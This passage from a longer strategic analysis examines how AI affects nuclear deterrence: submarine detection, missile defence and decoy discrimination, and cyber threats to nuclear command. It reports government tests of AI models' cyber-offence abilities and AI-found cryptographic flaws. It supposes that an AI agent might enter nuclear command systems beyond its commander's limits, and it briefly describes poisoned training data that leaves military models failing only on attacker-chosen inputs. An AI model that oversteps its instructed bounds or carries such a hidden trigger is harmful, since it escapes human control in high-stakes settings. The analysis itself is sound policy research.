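Cote (2019) writes that fears of technology making the oceans transparent have come and gone since the first American missile submarine went on patrol in 1960, and considers the latest ones unfounded for the United States. In *Transparent Oceans?* (2020), Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues warn that hiding ballistic missile submarines might become impossible.

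The engineer David Stupples renewed the prediction in an October 2025 article reprinted by Asia Times. He expects AI to connect sensors across the oceans and predict where submarines will go, and compares this to the way radar made aircraft detectable. China has an official programme with this aim. In *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent*, Graham and Singer describe a planned network of five layers, from the seabed to space. In August 2025 Chinese and Russian forces practised hunting submarines together near Vladivostok and shared their tracks in real time. The exercise showed that the two navies can exchange data, but it took place close to a Russian naval base, so it was a poor test of whether they could find an American submarine in the open Pacific.

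Some Chinese articles claim that such a network would cut the survival rate of enemy submarines to 5%. According to another Asia Times article, Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal of the Royal United Services Institute, a London research institute, reply that this would require many layers of connected sensors and probably a lot of data on how each target sounds. Navies seldom get good recordings of an opponent's newest submarines.

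The number of sensors is also a problem for drones. Stefanick imagines a relay in which one drone trails an American submarine until its battery runs low, then signals another to take over. If drones can signal to each other over 10 km, they must be spaced 10 km apart, because a handover could happen anywhere. Covering ten million square kilometres would take about 100,000 drones, plus many more in transit or under repair. Better batteries would not reduce the number on station, because the signalling range sets the spacing. A signal loud enough to carry 10 km would probably also alert the submarine's crew.

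Defenders can also use decoys to mislead an opponent searching for their submarines. A simple decoy is a loudspeaker playing a recording of a submarine, and generative AI could make the sound more convincing. Russia's Rubin design bureau advertises an underwater drone, the Surrogat, that can imitate a submarine and travel 1,400 km. Stefanick argues that new technology will help countries protect their submarines more than it helps opponents find them, because sensors, cables and drones are easier to maintain near home. For example, Horowitz (2026) told a US congressional commission in March that China could build extensive seabed sensors in the waters nearest its coast. American ballistic missile submarines do not need to enter those waters, but American attack submarines would have to do so to hunt Chinese submarines.

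A newer argument is that AI could speed up the invention of better sensors. According to SLDinfo's *AI and International Security* (2026), researchers are using generative AI to look for superconductors that might make widespread submarine detectors practical, but nobody has confirmed a breakthrough. This argument is harder to dismiss than claims about existing sensors, because the United States is building submarines that have to stay hidden for decades. Even with better materials, however, the cube law would still apply, and a country would have to build and maintain an ocean-wide network that its opponents could see and disrupt. Stefanick expects American submarines to remain essentially invulnerable at sea for at least 20 years, and Sanchez thinks a threat is highly unlikely in the coming decades. Both judgments are more reliable for today's sensors than for those of the 2040s.

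### Why small fleets are more exposed

Submarines may become easier to find in some waters but not others. Coastal waters and busy straits are much easier to watch than the deep ocean, so the risk to a country's submarine force depends on where its submarines have to go and how many it has.

Wu (2011), in *Survivability of China's Sea-Based Nuclear Forces*, judged China's Type 094 submarine to be noisy and vulnerable even in shallow water. Later versions are probably quieter, but to reach the open Pacific they still have to pass through straits that the United States and Japan monitor. If their missiles can reach their targets from home waters, Chinese submarines can avoid the straits and shelter in a bastion, an area of sea that a navy protects with aircraft, ships, mines and sensors.

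Russia also uses bastions, in the Barents Sea and the Sea of Okhotsk, and Stefanick puts its patrol areas at roughly the same size as China's. Compared with China, Russia has a somewhat larger fleet, quieter new submarines, direct access to the Arctic and a much larger land-based force to fall back on. American submarines can leave port for the open Atlantic or Pacific without passing an opponent's coast.

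Britain and France have quiet submarines and good access to the Atlantic, but each may have only one submarine at sea. An attacker that managed to trail it would have located every submarine that country had on patrol. *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a 2026 blog post, makes a similar point about larger powers. Most countries keep only a fraction of their submarines at sea in peacetime, and an attacker already knows where the rest are. Sending more to sea in a crisis would make the fleet safer.

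A small fleet can also create pressure in a crisis even if no one plans a disarming strike. In the Carnegie Endowment's *Tides of Change* (2018), Tong Zhao thinks that if non-nuclear forces, including drones, began to trail or attack China's ballistic missile submarines during a conventional conflict, Beijing might feel growing pressure to reconsider its promise never to use nuclear weapons first. This could happen even if the attacker were only hunting the attack submarines that threaten its ships. Software that finds more submarines without reliably telling the two kinds apart would make it more likely that the attacker targets missile submarines by mistake.

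## Missile defence

Mobile launchers and submarines protect a country's ability to retaliate by raising s in the retaliation formula. Missile defence raises d, the share of launched warheads that it stops. It can also help a country that strikes first, because the defence then has to stop only the weapons that the strike failed to destroy on the ground.

### How a shield can make a first strike more tempting

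Suppose a country has 100 interceptors, each of which always destroys one warhead, and its opponent has 1,500 warheads. If the opponent fires them all, the interceptors stop 100, or 7%, and 1,400 land. If the country instead strikes first and destroys 92% of the opponent's warheads, the opponent has 120 left, and its crews would probably fire them a few at a time as orders reached them. The interceptors would again stop 100, but that is now 83% of the attack, and 20 would land.

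Twenty nuclear warheads could still kill millions of people, so the shield would hardly make a first strike attractive in peacetime. The danger is greater in a crisis, when a leader who thinks nuclear war is coming anyway may compare 20 warheads with 1,400. The opponent can make the same comparison, which gives it a reason to fire early and to build more missiles over the years.

A missile shield is more useful to a country that can find its opponent's missiles and destroy them in a first strike. If the shield could stop 100 warheads and the strike left the opponent with 120, 20 would land, but if the strike left 240, 140 would land. Software that helped to find mobile launchers could therefore add more to the shield's value than better software in the shield itself.

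### Where AI fits into an interception

An interception begins when satellites detect the heat of a rocket's exhaust. Satellites and radars must then track the missile, and AI could help by combining data from different sensors. This matters most for hypersonic gliders, because their course is hard to predict. But AI cannot track a missile that no sensor detects, and maintaining sensor coverage is expensive. GAO (2026) notes that the Pentagon will have to replace each of its new tracking satellites about every five years.

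Telling warheads from decoys is harder. Above the atmosphere there is no air resistance, so a light balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead. The defender has to look for small differences in temperature, shape or motion, and machine learning is good at this kind of pattern recognition. The table shows how much machine learning could help the shield of 100 perfect interceptors if each warhead came with four decoys and the defender fired at random at the objects the software had not ruled out.

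| Decoys the software rules out | Warheads landing, of 120 | Warheads landing, of 1,500 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1,480 |
| Three-quarters | 70 | 1,450 |
| All | 20 | 1,400 |

Software that perfectly distinguishes warheads from decoys cuts the damage from the ragged retaliation by 80%, but cuts the damage from the full attack by only 5%. Better discrimination would therefore help a country that had struck first far more than one that had been struck. The software could also mistake real warheads for decoys. If it did this with 5% of them, six of the 120 would get through however many interceptors the defender had.

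The defender must then assign interceptors to targets and assess whether they hit. Suppose each interceptor has an 80% chance of success. Firing two at every warhead gives a 96% chance of destroying it, and 100 interceptors can engage 50 warheads. If there is time to fire one, check the result and fire the second only after a miss, the defender uses an average of 1.2 interceptors per warhead, so the same 100 can engage about 83. Fast assessment could therefore add as much capacity as 67 extra interceptors, but it would not help once the interceptors had run out.

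Physics sets a tighter limit on interceptors in orbit. They would hit a missile during its boost phase, the three to five minutes when its engine is burning, before it releases decoys. The Congressional Budget Office's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026), as quoted in TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome*, estimates that engaging ten missiles launched together would take 7,800 interceptors in orbit. Satellites in low orbit cannot hover over one country, so only about 20 would be close enough at any moment. Air resistance would bring each one down after about five years, so keeping 7,800 in orbit for 20 years would take roughly 30,000.

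Faster decisions could reduce the number of interceptors needed. Suppose a missile's engine burns for 180 seconds, and detection, decision and launch take 60 of them. An interceptor averaging 5 km a second could reach a missile 600 km away before the engine stops. If automation cut the 60 seconds to 30, the interceptor could reach 750 km and cover about 56% more area, so a network would need 5,000 interceptors instead of 7,800. This is probably the strongest technical argument for leaving people out of the decision. The network would still be vast for stopping ten missiles, and 100 missiles launched together from one region would require about ten times as many interceptors.

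### What the Pentagon wants AI to do

Golden Dome's planners mostly want AI for these rapid decisions. In written testimony to a House subcommittee, Berkowitz (2026), the Pentagon official in charge of space policy, described an "artificial intelligence-enabled" system that would manage sensors and interceptors on land, at sea and in space. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, told senators that AI would interpret more data and produce better firing instructions (Senate Armed Services Committee, *To Receive Testimony on the Department of Defense Missile Defense Activities*, 2026).

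The Missile Defense Agency, which develops and tests many of the weapons, has a similar aim. Its director, Collins (2026), writes that the agency is already building AI into how it chooses weapons and allocates resources, which matters most against large attacks in several waves. Collins does not say how much AI improves these decisions. At the Senate hearing, Collins also named AI and machine learning among the areas where the agency might still lack expertise.

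Officials differ on how many decisions people would still make. An official quoted by Breaking Defense (2026) expects AI to sift data and "rapidly present options to decision-makers". The Army's plan, as described by Defense News (2025), goes further. It is to define what the operators of air-defence systems do, work out which data lead to each decision, and write algorithms to do the same. Lisa Porter, a former senior Pentagon official, argues that a defence against massed missiles must make its decisions without human input (Sherman, 2025, *Golden Dome requires fully autonomous battle management, former DOD official says*). A mistaken interception would be far less serious than a mistaken nuclear launch, but destroying another country's space rocket during a crisis could look like the start of a war.

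Plans for using AI against decoys are less clear. In *Pentagon Says Golden Dome -- "Generational Investment" -- Takes Flight*, Osborn suggests that algorithms could pick out the real targets by comparing sensor data with a large database, but this is commentary, not an official plan. Collins describes a new radar, better classification software for older radars and a satellite sensor for the same job, but does not call any of them AI.

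### What exists and what remains a plan

In May 2025 Donald Trump said that the Golden Dome system would be ready within three years, cost $175 billion and protect the United States "close to 100%", according to The Spokesman-Review's *Defense panels still not clear on Golden Dome's attributes*. The present defence against long-range missiles is much smaller. It has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California, and even a moderate attack would probably overwhelm them, according to the Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome needs a price tag and a clear objective to succeed*. If two interceptors were fired at each warhead, they could engage 22 warheads.

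Guetlein announced a narrower plan in September 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). The first stage, due by 2028, would connect existing systems to defend against "rogue" states and against decapitation, a surprise attack on national leaders. The second, due by 2035, would add new technology. Defense Daily's *NORTHCOM's JTF-Gold Helping Set Up Defensive Cyber for Golden Dome* suggests that the 2028 version could be little more than today's system with some shorter-range defences and extra protection for Washington and Strategic Command.

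| Element | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| 44 ground-based interceptors | In service |
| Long Range Discrimination Radar in Alaska | In service; the Space Force took it over in February 2026 |
| AI-enabled battle management | In development |
| Next Generation Interceptor | Flight tests of the full system due in 2029, delivery in 2030 |
| Satellite sensor to tell warheads from decoys | Two prototypes due for launch in 2029 |
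| Space-based interceptors | Parts tested on the ground; flight tests due from 2027 |

Tests of the ground-based system support only modest claims. It failed three consecutive tests in the early 2010s, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, and first hit an intercontinental-class target in 2017. The agency's director defended the 2017 test as realistic in Defense Daily's *Missile Defense Head Explains Test Success, Relation To Realistic Threat*. According to an official assessment quoted in CSIS's *DoD Report*, the system can stop "a small number" of missiles that carry "simple countermeasures", a much smaller and less sophisticated attack than 120 warheads with good decoys.

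More recent tests have covered only parts of the problem. In 2025 the new Alaskan radar tracked a live intercontinental-type target for the first time, but DVIDS's *Long Range Discrimination Radar (LRDR) successfully tracks ballistic missile during test (FTX-26a)* reports that the interception was simulated. The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, also lists a real interception of a medium-range missile near Guam, but only a simulated one of a manoeuvring hypersonic missile. American and Israeli defences stopped many Iranian missiles in 2024, 2025 and 2026, but those missiles had much shorter ranges than intercontinental ones. Collins reports that American forces used hundreds of THAAD interceptors to defend Israel.

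Guetlein said in August 2026 that 12 companies had passed the first ground tests for the space-based interceptors. The Pentagon has since dropped SpaceX and two other firms from the contest to write software for managing the interceptor network because their results were weak, according to a Bloomberg story cited in The Insider's *SpaceX исключили из конкурса на разработку одного из ключевых компонентов системы ПРО*. It also dropped two more firms from work on launching the interceptors from their satellites. No country has yet deployed space-based interceptors.

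The official estimate of the cost through 2035 is about $185 billion (Guetlein 2026), of which Congress had appropriated $22.9 billion by April. The Congressional Budget Office estimates $1.2 trillion over 20 years. Guetlein objects that the office is pricing a different system, which is plausible because it worked from Trump's much broader executive order of January 2025. But the Pentagon refused the office's requests for briefings, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the gap comes from differences in design and how much from optimism in the official estimate.

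Space-based interceptors make up about 60% of the larger figure, and Guetlein has said they will not go into production if they are unaffordable (MeriTalk's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years*). Funding is already uncertain. The administration wanted about $18 billion for 2027 through a budget bill that one party can pass alone. The Republican leader in the Senate called that unlikely in September, and Democrats take control of Congress in January.

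### The objections and the American reply

Russia and China made their fullest criticism of US missile defence in a joint statement in May 2025. According to *China, Russia Sharpen 'Golden Dome' Missile Defense Critique* (Liang, 2025), they fear that the United States could attack their nuclear forces with precise conventional weapons, or with a mix of conventional and nuclear ones, and then use Golden Dome to intercept a "radically weakened retaliatory strike". They also accused Washington of rejecting the link between offensive and defensive arms, which the United States and the Soviet Union had recognised in 1990.

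Their statement of May 2026 called the project "an obvious threat to strategic stability" and objected to plans to destroy missiles before launch (quoted in The Standard, 2026). They had raised the same point a year earlier, using the American term "left-of-launch" (Xinhua, *China, Russia urge nuclear-weapon states to abandon Cold War mentality*, 2025). Guetlein confirmed to senators that the programme includes such methods but gave no details. An attack on missiles before launch is hard to distinguish from a first strike, so this part of the complaint has some basis.

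Berkowitz rejected this reasoning at the Senate hearing, saying that stability "cannot be based on U.S. societal vulnerability to assured retaliation". Berkowitz said that Russia and China build their own defences but object to American ones because they want to keep their power to threaten. In the written testimony, Berkowitz added that Golden Dome would protect American retaliatory forces and so reduce an adversary's incentive to strike first.

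The argument about retaliatory forces is sound but incomplete. Defending silos and command posts raises the owner's s and c without shielding its cities from retaliation, and the planned defence against decapitation would do some of this. But Guetlein also told senators that the system would cover the entire country, including Alaska and Hawaii, and defending cities lowers the other side's R. The comparison with Russian and Chinese defences is weaker. Liang notes that neither country has announced a large-scale national shield, and that Russia's system around Moscow can stop only a limited number of long-range missiles.

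The Congressional Budget Office expects that Russia or China could overwhelm even its $1.2 trillion system with their current forces. This addresses fears about the shield alone, but not the concern in the joint statement, which is about the forces that would be left after a first strike. The office adds that the system's strategic effect depends on how capable adversaries believe it is. The Pentagon keeps the number of interceptors secret, which gives cautious planners in Moscow and Beijing reason to assume it is high. AI makes their estimates even harder, because satellites can photograph interceptor silos but not a software update that helps the system rule out more decoys.

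Russian specialists have been less worried about missile defence than their government. None of those in the December 2021 survey ranked it first. They answered three years before Golden Dome, when American missile defence consisted of a few dozen interceptors, so some might rank it higher today.

### How AI could help missiles get through

An attacker could also use AI to design decoys that look more like warheads to radar and infrared sensors. Guetlein's testimony lists decoys, multiple warheads and autonomous systems among adversaries' responses to American defences, although it does not say that they use AI to design decoys. In the earlier example, 70 of the 120 warheads got through when software ruled out three-quarters of the decoys. If the attacker doubled its decoys to eight per warhead, about 87 would get through against the same software.

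The defender also has less data to learn from. It rarely sees an opponent's best decoys in flight, so it has to train and test its software partly on simulations. Sherman (2025), in *DOT&E warns of key missile defense assessment gap as MDA pulls funding*, reports that the Pentagon's test office warned in early 2025 that the Missile Defense Agency was struggling to keep up with new missiles, electronic warfare and countermeasures. Software trained on outdated simulations could misidentify an unfamiliar decoy with high confidence.

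Manoeuvring missiles add to the problem. Collins says defenders should assume that every missile can change course throughout its flight, and better onboard software could improve the timing of those changes. It is therefore unclear whether AI will help missiles or defences more. Decoys are usually cheaper than interceptors, which favours the side launching the missiles, but a country with few surviving missiles can make little use of that advantage.

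Planning software might help such a country most. After a first strike, it could work out which weapons remained, reassign their targets and time the launches so that the warheads arrived together, making them harder to stop. A defence that can engage ten missiles at once would cope much better with 120 spread over a day than with 120 in ten minutes. The coordination would work only if the new plan could still reach the crews.

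## Cyber attack on nuclear command and control

Missiles that survive a first strike are no use for retaliation if their crews never receive a launch order. In the retaliation formula, c is the chance that the order arrives. Nuclear powers have long feared that an attacker could lower c by killing their leaders or bombing their command posts. A cyber attack might lower c without an explosion, and the victim might not notice until it tried to send the order.

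### The parts of the system

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) lists the five functions that American doctrine assigns to nuclear command: managing the forces, planning, monitoring events, making decisions and directing the forces. Directing the forces includes ordering them to stop an attack or disable weapons, as well as to launch. Shanahan is a retired US Air Force general who led Project Maven, the programme behind the targeting software that American forces used in Iran.

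Satellites and radars detect a possible attack, command centres assess the data, and the leader hears the assessment and decides how to respond. Any order then travels by cable, radio, satellite or aircraft to the crews, who check that it is genuine before acting on it. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate nuclear command systems, and many ordinary military networks pass information to them. Shanahan thinks the boundary between nuclear and ordinary military networks is even less clear in some other nuclear states.

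### How cyber activity could unsettle it

An attacker could try to block the launch order or delay it until it was useless. In the earlier example, 600 warheads survived a first strike and 540 could get past the defences. Even if a cyber attack had a 90% chance of blocking the order, the attacker would face a 10% chance that about 540 warheads landed. The attacker could not rehearse on the real network without risking discovery, and a routine update might remove its access at any time. Few leaders would take that risk. But a 10% chance of being able to retaliate would not reassure the defender, so a cyber weapon that is too unreliable for a planned first strike could still frighten its target.

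Corrupting warning data could do as much harm. If a country plans to launch its missiles on warning of an attack, an attacker who hid an incoming strike from its sensors could destroy those missiles before they were launched. An attacker could also create a false warning. A nuclear opponent would have little reason to do this, since it would risk provoking a launch against itself, but a third country or a terrorist group might.

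Espionage is probably far more common than either. Nuclear powers want to know how their opponents' command systems work, partly so that they can judge whether an alert is serious. But the access that lets an intruder copy data often lets it damage the system too, so a defender who discovers the intruder may not be able to tell whether it meant to spy or to attack. In quiet times the defender would probably assume spying. If the defender discovered the same intrusion during a crisis, it could easily mistake it for preparation for an attack, even if the intrusion was years old.

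A government can also doubt its command network without a cyber attack. In October 2010, launch crews at a base in Wyoming lost contact with 50 American nuclear missiles for nearly an hour. The Air Force blamed a hardware fault, but a crew cannot immediately tell a fault from sabotage. One remedy is to let commanders act without a new order. British missile submarines carry sealed letters in which the prime minister tells the commander what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. Such arrangements make retaliation more likely when communications fail, but they can also make an unauthorised launch easier.

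### Entanglement

Nuclear and conventional forces are entangled when they share sensors, communications or bases, so that an attack on one threatens the other. For example, American early-warning satellites detect nuclear missiles and also help regional defences intercept conventional ones. In *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018), Acton argues that this overlap could lead to a nuclear war that neither side intended.

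If American defences kept stopping China's conventional missiles during a war over Taiwan, China might attack the satellites that support those defences. The United States would then lose some of its ability to detect a nuclear attack, and might conclude that one was coming. It might also fear that further losses would soon leave it unable to limit the damage from a nuclear attack, and act while it still could. China might fear for the survival of its nuclear deterrent if the United States attacked communications that served both its conventional and nuclear forces. In its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States warned that it might consider using nuclear weapons in response to a significant non-nuclear attack on its nuclear command or warning systems.

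Ukraine's drone attacks on Russian early-warning radars did not lead to nuclear use, which suggests that governments can tolerate some damage of this kind. Tolerating it was easier in this case, however, because Ukraine has no nuclear weapons and Moscow had little reason to expect a Ukrainian nuclear strike to follow.

Cyber attack makes entanglement more dangerous because attackers may not know what the system they have entered does. A pilot who bombs a radar at least knows that it is a radar, but an intruder in a military network may find a server that handles messages for several units without learning that one of them commands nuclear missiles.

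### Why attribution takes so long

The source of a cyber attack is harder to identify than that of a ballistic missile. Satellites detect the heat of a missile's engine soon after launch, which shows where it came from, and the flight between Russia and the United States takes about 30 minutes. To identify a cyber attacker, investigators have to examine the damaged machines, trace activity through computers in several countries, and compare it with earlier attacks and secret intelligence. Karasev points out that attackers can work anonymously and across borders with readily available components.

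On 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, a cyber attack disabled thousands of modems on the Viasat satellite network, which the Ukrainian armed forces used. The United States, Britain and the European Union publicly blamed Russia on 10 May, 75 days later. They may well have known much sooner, since governments often delay naming an attacker until their allies agree or to protect their sources. But even identifying the attacker within a day would be too slow for a leader who has to decide during a missile's flight.

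On 27 November 2026, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions announced disruption to its online services, and it later confirmed a cyber attack. On 30 November, the prime minister said the attackers appeared to have used AI tools, but the government had not yet named a culprit, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*.

AI could speed up investigations of cyber attacks by reading computer logs much faster than people can. It could also make attackers harder to identify, because investigators often recognise a group by its tools and habits, and these may become more alike if groups rely on the same few AI models. In a nuclear crisis, leaders would probably have to guess who was responsible, and they would suspect the country they already feared.

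### Known weaknesses and existing protection

The best public evidence of cyber weaknesses concerns American weapons in general. In October 2018 GAO reported that Pentagon testers had found serious cyber weaknesses in nearly all the weapon systems under development that they tested between 2012 and 2017. In one test, two people got into a system in an hour and took full control of it in a day. One programme had corrected only one of the 20 weaknesses found in an earlier assessment, and some officials dismissed the test results as unrealistic. In a follow-up in March 2021, GAO found that the Pentagon had improved its testing and guidance, but that three of the five contracts GAO examined had contained no cybersecurity requirements when awarded.

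GAO's findings show that officials can be confident in a system that a small team could take over in a day. GAO did not identify the systems involved, so the findings are not direct evidence about nuclear command. Karasev acknowledges that secrecy makes it hard to estimate the overall threat to nuclear systems.

Karasev describes three protections for specialised military systems. Their designs are closed, so attackers know less about them than about commercial products. Operators usually keep them off public networks. Many also use old components, which are less likely to contain functions that an outsider has secretly added. In 2016 GAO found that a system for coordinating American nuclear forces still ran on a 1970s computer with eight-inch floppy disks. The computer's age made maintenance a problem, but it also meant that few attackers would have had a similar machine on which to test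 an attack.

All three protections are weakening. The US Air Force replaced the floppy disks in 2019, and Russia's defence ministry said its missile forces would complete their move to digital communications by 2020. Karasev warns that upgrades and repairs can introduce new flaws. Isolated systems still need parts, software and people from outside. Karasev cites a 2017 study that found British missile submarines vulnerable to cyber attack despite their isolation.

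Redundancy is the other main protection. Suppose an order can travel by four separate routes and an attacker has a 20% chance of blocking each one. The chance of blocking all four is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. If all four routes use the same software, and there is a 10% chance that the attacker knows a flaw that would disable them together, the chance that no order arrives rises to about 10%. A fifth route with the same software would hardly help. A country that modernises by putting common commercial software on every route could therefore lose much of the benefit of having several.

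### What tests of AI models found in 2026

In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, had several of them attempt a simulated 32-step attack on a small company network. AISI estimated that the attack would take a human expert 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of its ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off security alerts.

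By December AISI had built a much harder test, called Zero Energy, with help from the security company SpecterOps. It simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The network has separate parts for business, management and research, and its protections include encrypted or signed internal traffic and software that automatically detects intruders. AISI had deliberately left a way in to the earlier test, but did not do so in this one. It told the models to gain administrative control of the research part and gave them no further guidance.

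AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 out of 11, with a twelfth cut short by an unrelated fault. GPT-6.2 Astra had a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours, compared with $429 and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra.

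The models formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its earlier simulated networks. They succeeded in all 23 completed runs, which leaves little doubt that they can reliably take over this network. But every run used the same network, so the results do not show how often the models would succeed on others.

AISI's test was also easier than a real attack in several ways, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI disabled the models' safeguards. No person or AI system was watching for intruders or responding to them, and one set of built-in Windows protections was off because it did not work well in the simulation. A setup error also let the models reach protected internal systems from the start, although they had no login details. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of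 Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against reading the results as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. He also noted that the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber tests and found Claude Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. Most of these tests measure how well a model exploits known flaws. Epoch AI was less sure how much better the model was at finding new flaws, because earlier models were already good at this and companies had probably increased their spending on the search.

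Some evidence also suggests that unfamiliar equipment offers less protection than it used to. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend 2026) describes a laboratory test in which the consultancy Booz Allen tried AI models on industrial control systems. The models met every objective in eight scenarios and moved physical equipment. In one case they went from the edge of a network to its industrial controls in just over 16 minutes. Booz Allen sells cybersecurity services, so it has some interest in alarming results. Manuals for industrial equipment are also much easier to find than those for nuclear command systems.

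### What the tests imply for isolated military networks

None of these tests used a nuclear command system. The table compares Zero Energy with what a well-run isolated network for nuclear command would probably look like.

| Zero Energy | Isolated nuclear command network | Effect on the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Models began with access to internal systems | An attacker would first have to get in | Overstates the threat |
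| Nobody watched for intruders | Staff would monitor it constantly | Overstates the threat |
| Common business software | Much custom or old equipment | Probably overstates the threat |
| One goal, with no fixed time | Several routes to disrupt together at a chosen moment | Overstates the threat |
| No cloud services | No cloud services | Makes the test more relevant |
| No human help and a small budget | A state could add specialists, spies and far more money | Understates the threat |

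The most important difference is the lack of outside access. AI agents did well in Zero Energy partly because they could try something, look at the result and adapt. An attacker who cannot communicate with the target has to plan much more in advance. The tests are therefore little evidence that AI could stop a launch order on a properly isolated network, but better evidence that an attacker who did get in would need less time and fewer experts than before. A government should therefore rely less on its custom systems being hard to attack.

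The networks connected to nuclear command are more exposed than the command systems themselves. They include those of suppliers, maintenance contractors, staff offices and conventional forces that share satellites with nuclear ones. The NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks from September 2026, according to IBTimes UK. The attacks exploited known weaknesses but were faster, more persistent and cheaper than before. If such attacks become more frequent, defenders of these networks will find more intruders whose purpose they cannot determine.

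AI agents could also make entanglement more dangerous. In Zero Energy, the models received a goal and chose their own route to it. A commander who sent such an agent against an opponent's conventional forces could instruct it to avoid nuclear systems, but the commander might not know which systems those were, and the agent might be unable to identify them. Shanahan expects it to be much harder to enforce limits on advanced agents than to direct them towards particular tasks. An agent could therefore enter a nuclear command system that no one had decided to attack.

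### Weaknesses in cryptography

Military networks use cryptography to keep messages secret and to prove who sent them. On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that each company's researchers, while testing unreleased models, had discovered flaws in certain cryptographic methods on which internet security relies. Because the flaws are mathematical, a simple software fix would not remove them. The companies reported them to the US government and did not publish their methods. They said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US post-quantum standards, which are newer methods meant to resist quantum computers.

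Three days earlier the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American government communications, had urged operators of national security systems to move to these standards faster. Such systems include military command and control, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*. One of the NSA's priorities is the signatures that prove a device's built-in software is genuine, because some equipment is difficult or impossible to update after purchase. This could be a serious problem for nuclear forces, which keep equipment for decades.

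The new standards also need testing. On 30 November Anthropic disclosed a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind two of them, although experts said that it fell far short of breaking either. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had described two results that did not affect systems in use: a serious weakness in HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature method, and a better attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher.

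These findings do not show that anyone can read or forge a launch order. The United States, for example, authenticates its orders with codes it distributes in advance, a method that does not depend on the mathematics that protects websites. The findings may have a greater effect on what other governments believe. Russia and China know that the NSA has details of weaknesses they cannot see, and must consider whether their own communications have the same weaknesses. If they decide that the United States might be able to read their military traffic, they will have less confidence in their ability to retaliate, whether or not they are right.

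The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to suspend their cryptography research. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) notes that they appear to be continuing it. The companies argue that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. This is a reasonable argument for finding weaknesses early, provided that defenders can replace the affected systems before attackers find the same weaknesses. Both companies plan to complete their own move in the first half of 2027, but a military with thousands of older devices would struggle to move that quickly.

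### AI as a defence

The skills that help a model attack a network can also help the network's owner repair it. Anthropic first gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations through Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software. Epoch AI found that 21 notable organisations disclosed 142% more serious flaws in April 2026 than their 2025 average, and 262% more in May. Higher spending on searching for flaws, rather than a better model, may explain the increase. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said that advanced models had done a year's worth of testing in under three weeks.

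Claude Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, and raised four false alarms. Curl's developers had already checked the code heavily, including with other AI tools. If intensive checking can remove most of the flaws that such tools can find, this is encouraging for nuclear command, because software for sending a launch order should be small enough to check very thoroughly.

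AI can also find weaknesses that arise from the way systems fit together. In a separate experiment, AISI used a model to search a cloud system for such weaknesses. For less than £150, the model found five steps that together let an ordinary user reach other people's data. AISI thought a routine review would probably have missed this route. A search of the links between nuclear command and the ordinary networks around it might be especially useful, because no single office is likely to understand all of them.

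Defenders have an advantage because they can give a model the full design of a network and let it practise on an exact copy, while an attacker has to discover the design first. AI can also monitor a working network. MeriTalk's *DISA Official Urges Shift in Cyber Defense as AI Accelerates Threats* reports that Alex Hornberger, an official at the agency that runs the Pentagon's networks, wants to automate routine monitoring so that staff can concentrate on new threats. It also reports a warning from an adviser at the software company Splunk that people still need to supervise automated responses because these can disrupt the network. On a nuclear command network, software that wrongly shut down a communications link would cause the same kind of disruption as an attack.

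Weaknesses take longer to fix than to find. Haigh advises organisations to deal with them within hours, but a nuclear command system may need months of testing before its operators can safely change anything. Until then, a list of its flaws would be valuable to spies. In an open letter in August 2026, technology companies including OpenAI and Anthropic described a "defenders' window" in which to fix old weaknesses, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026). Repairs to nuclear systems may not be finished in that time.

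Even so, cyber defence is better for stability than most of the technologies discussed so far. A country that secures its own command network raises its own c without weakening its opponent's ability to retaliate, as a missile shield would. If both sides do this, both have less reason to fire early. However, better monitoring will also uncover more foreign spying, and a discovery during a crisis could cause alarm.

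### Manipulated data and inputs

An opponent can attack military systems that use AI by corrupting their training data or feeding them misleading inputs, as Karasev described. In image recognition, a very small change to a picture can completely change the result. Engineers can often restore ordinary software from a clean copy, but they may have to retrain a model whose training data was corrupted. They may also not notice the corruption, because the model could pass every normal test and fail only on inputs the attacker chose.

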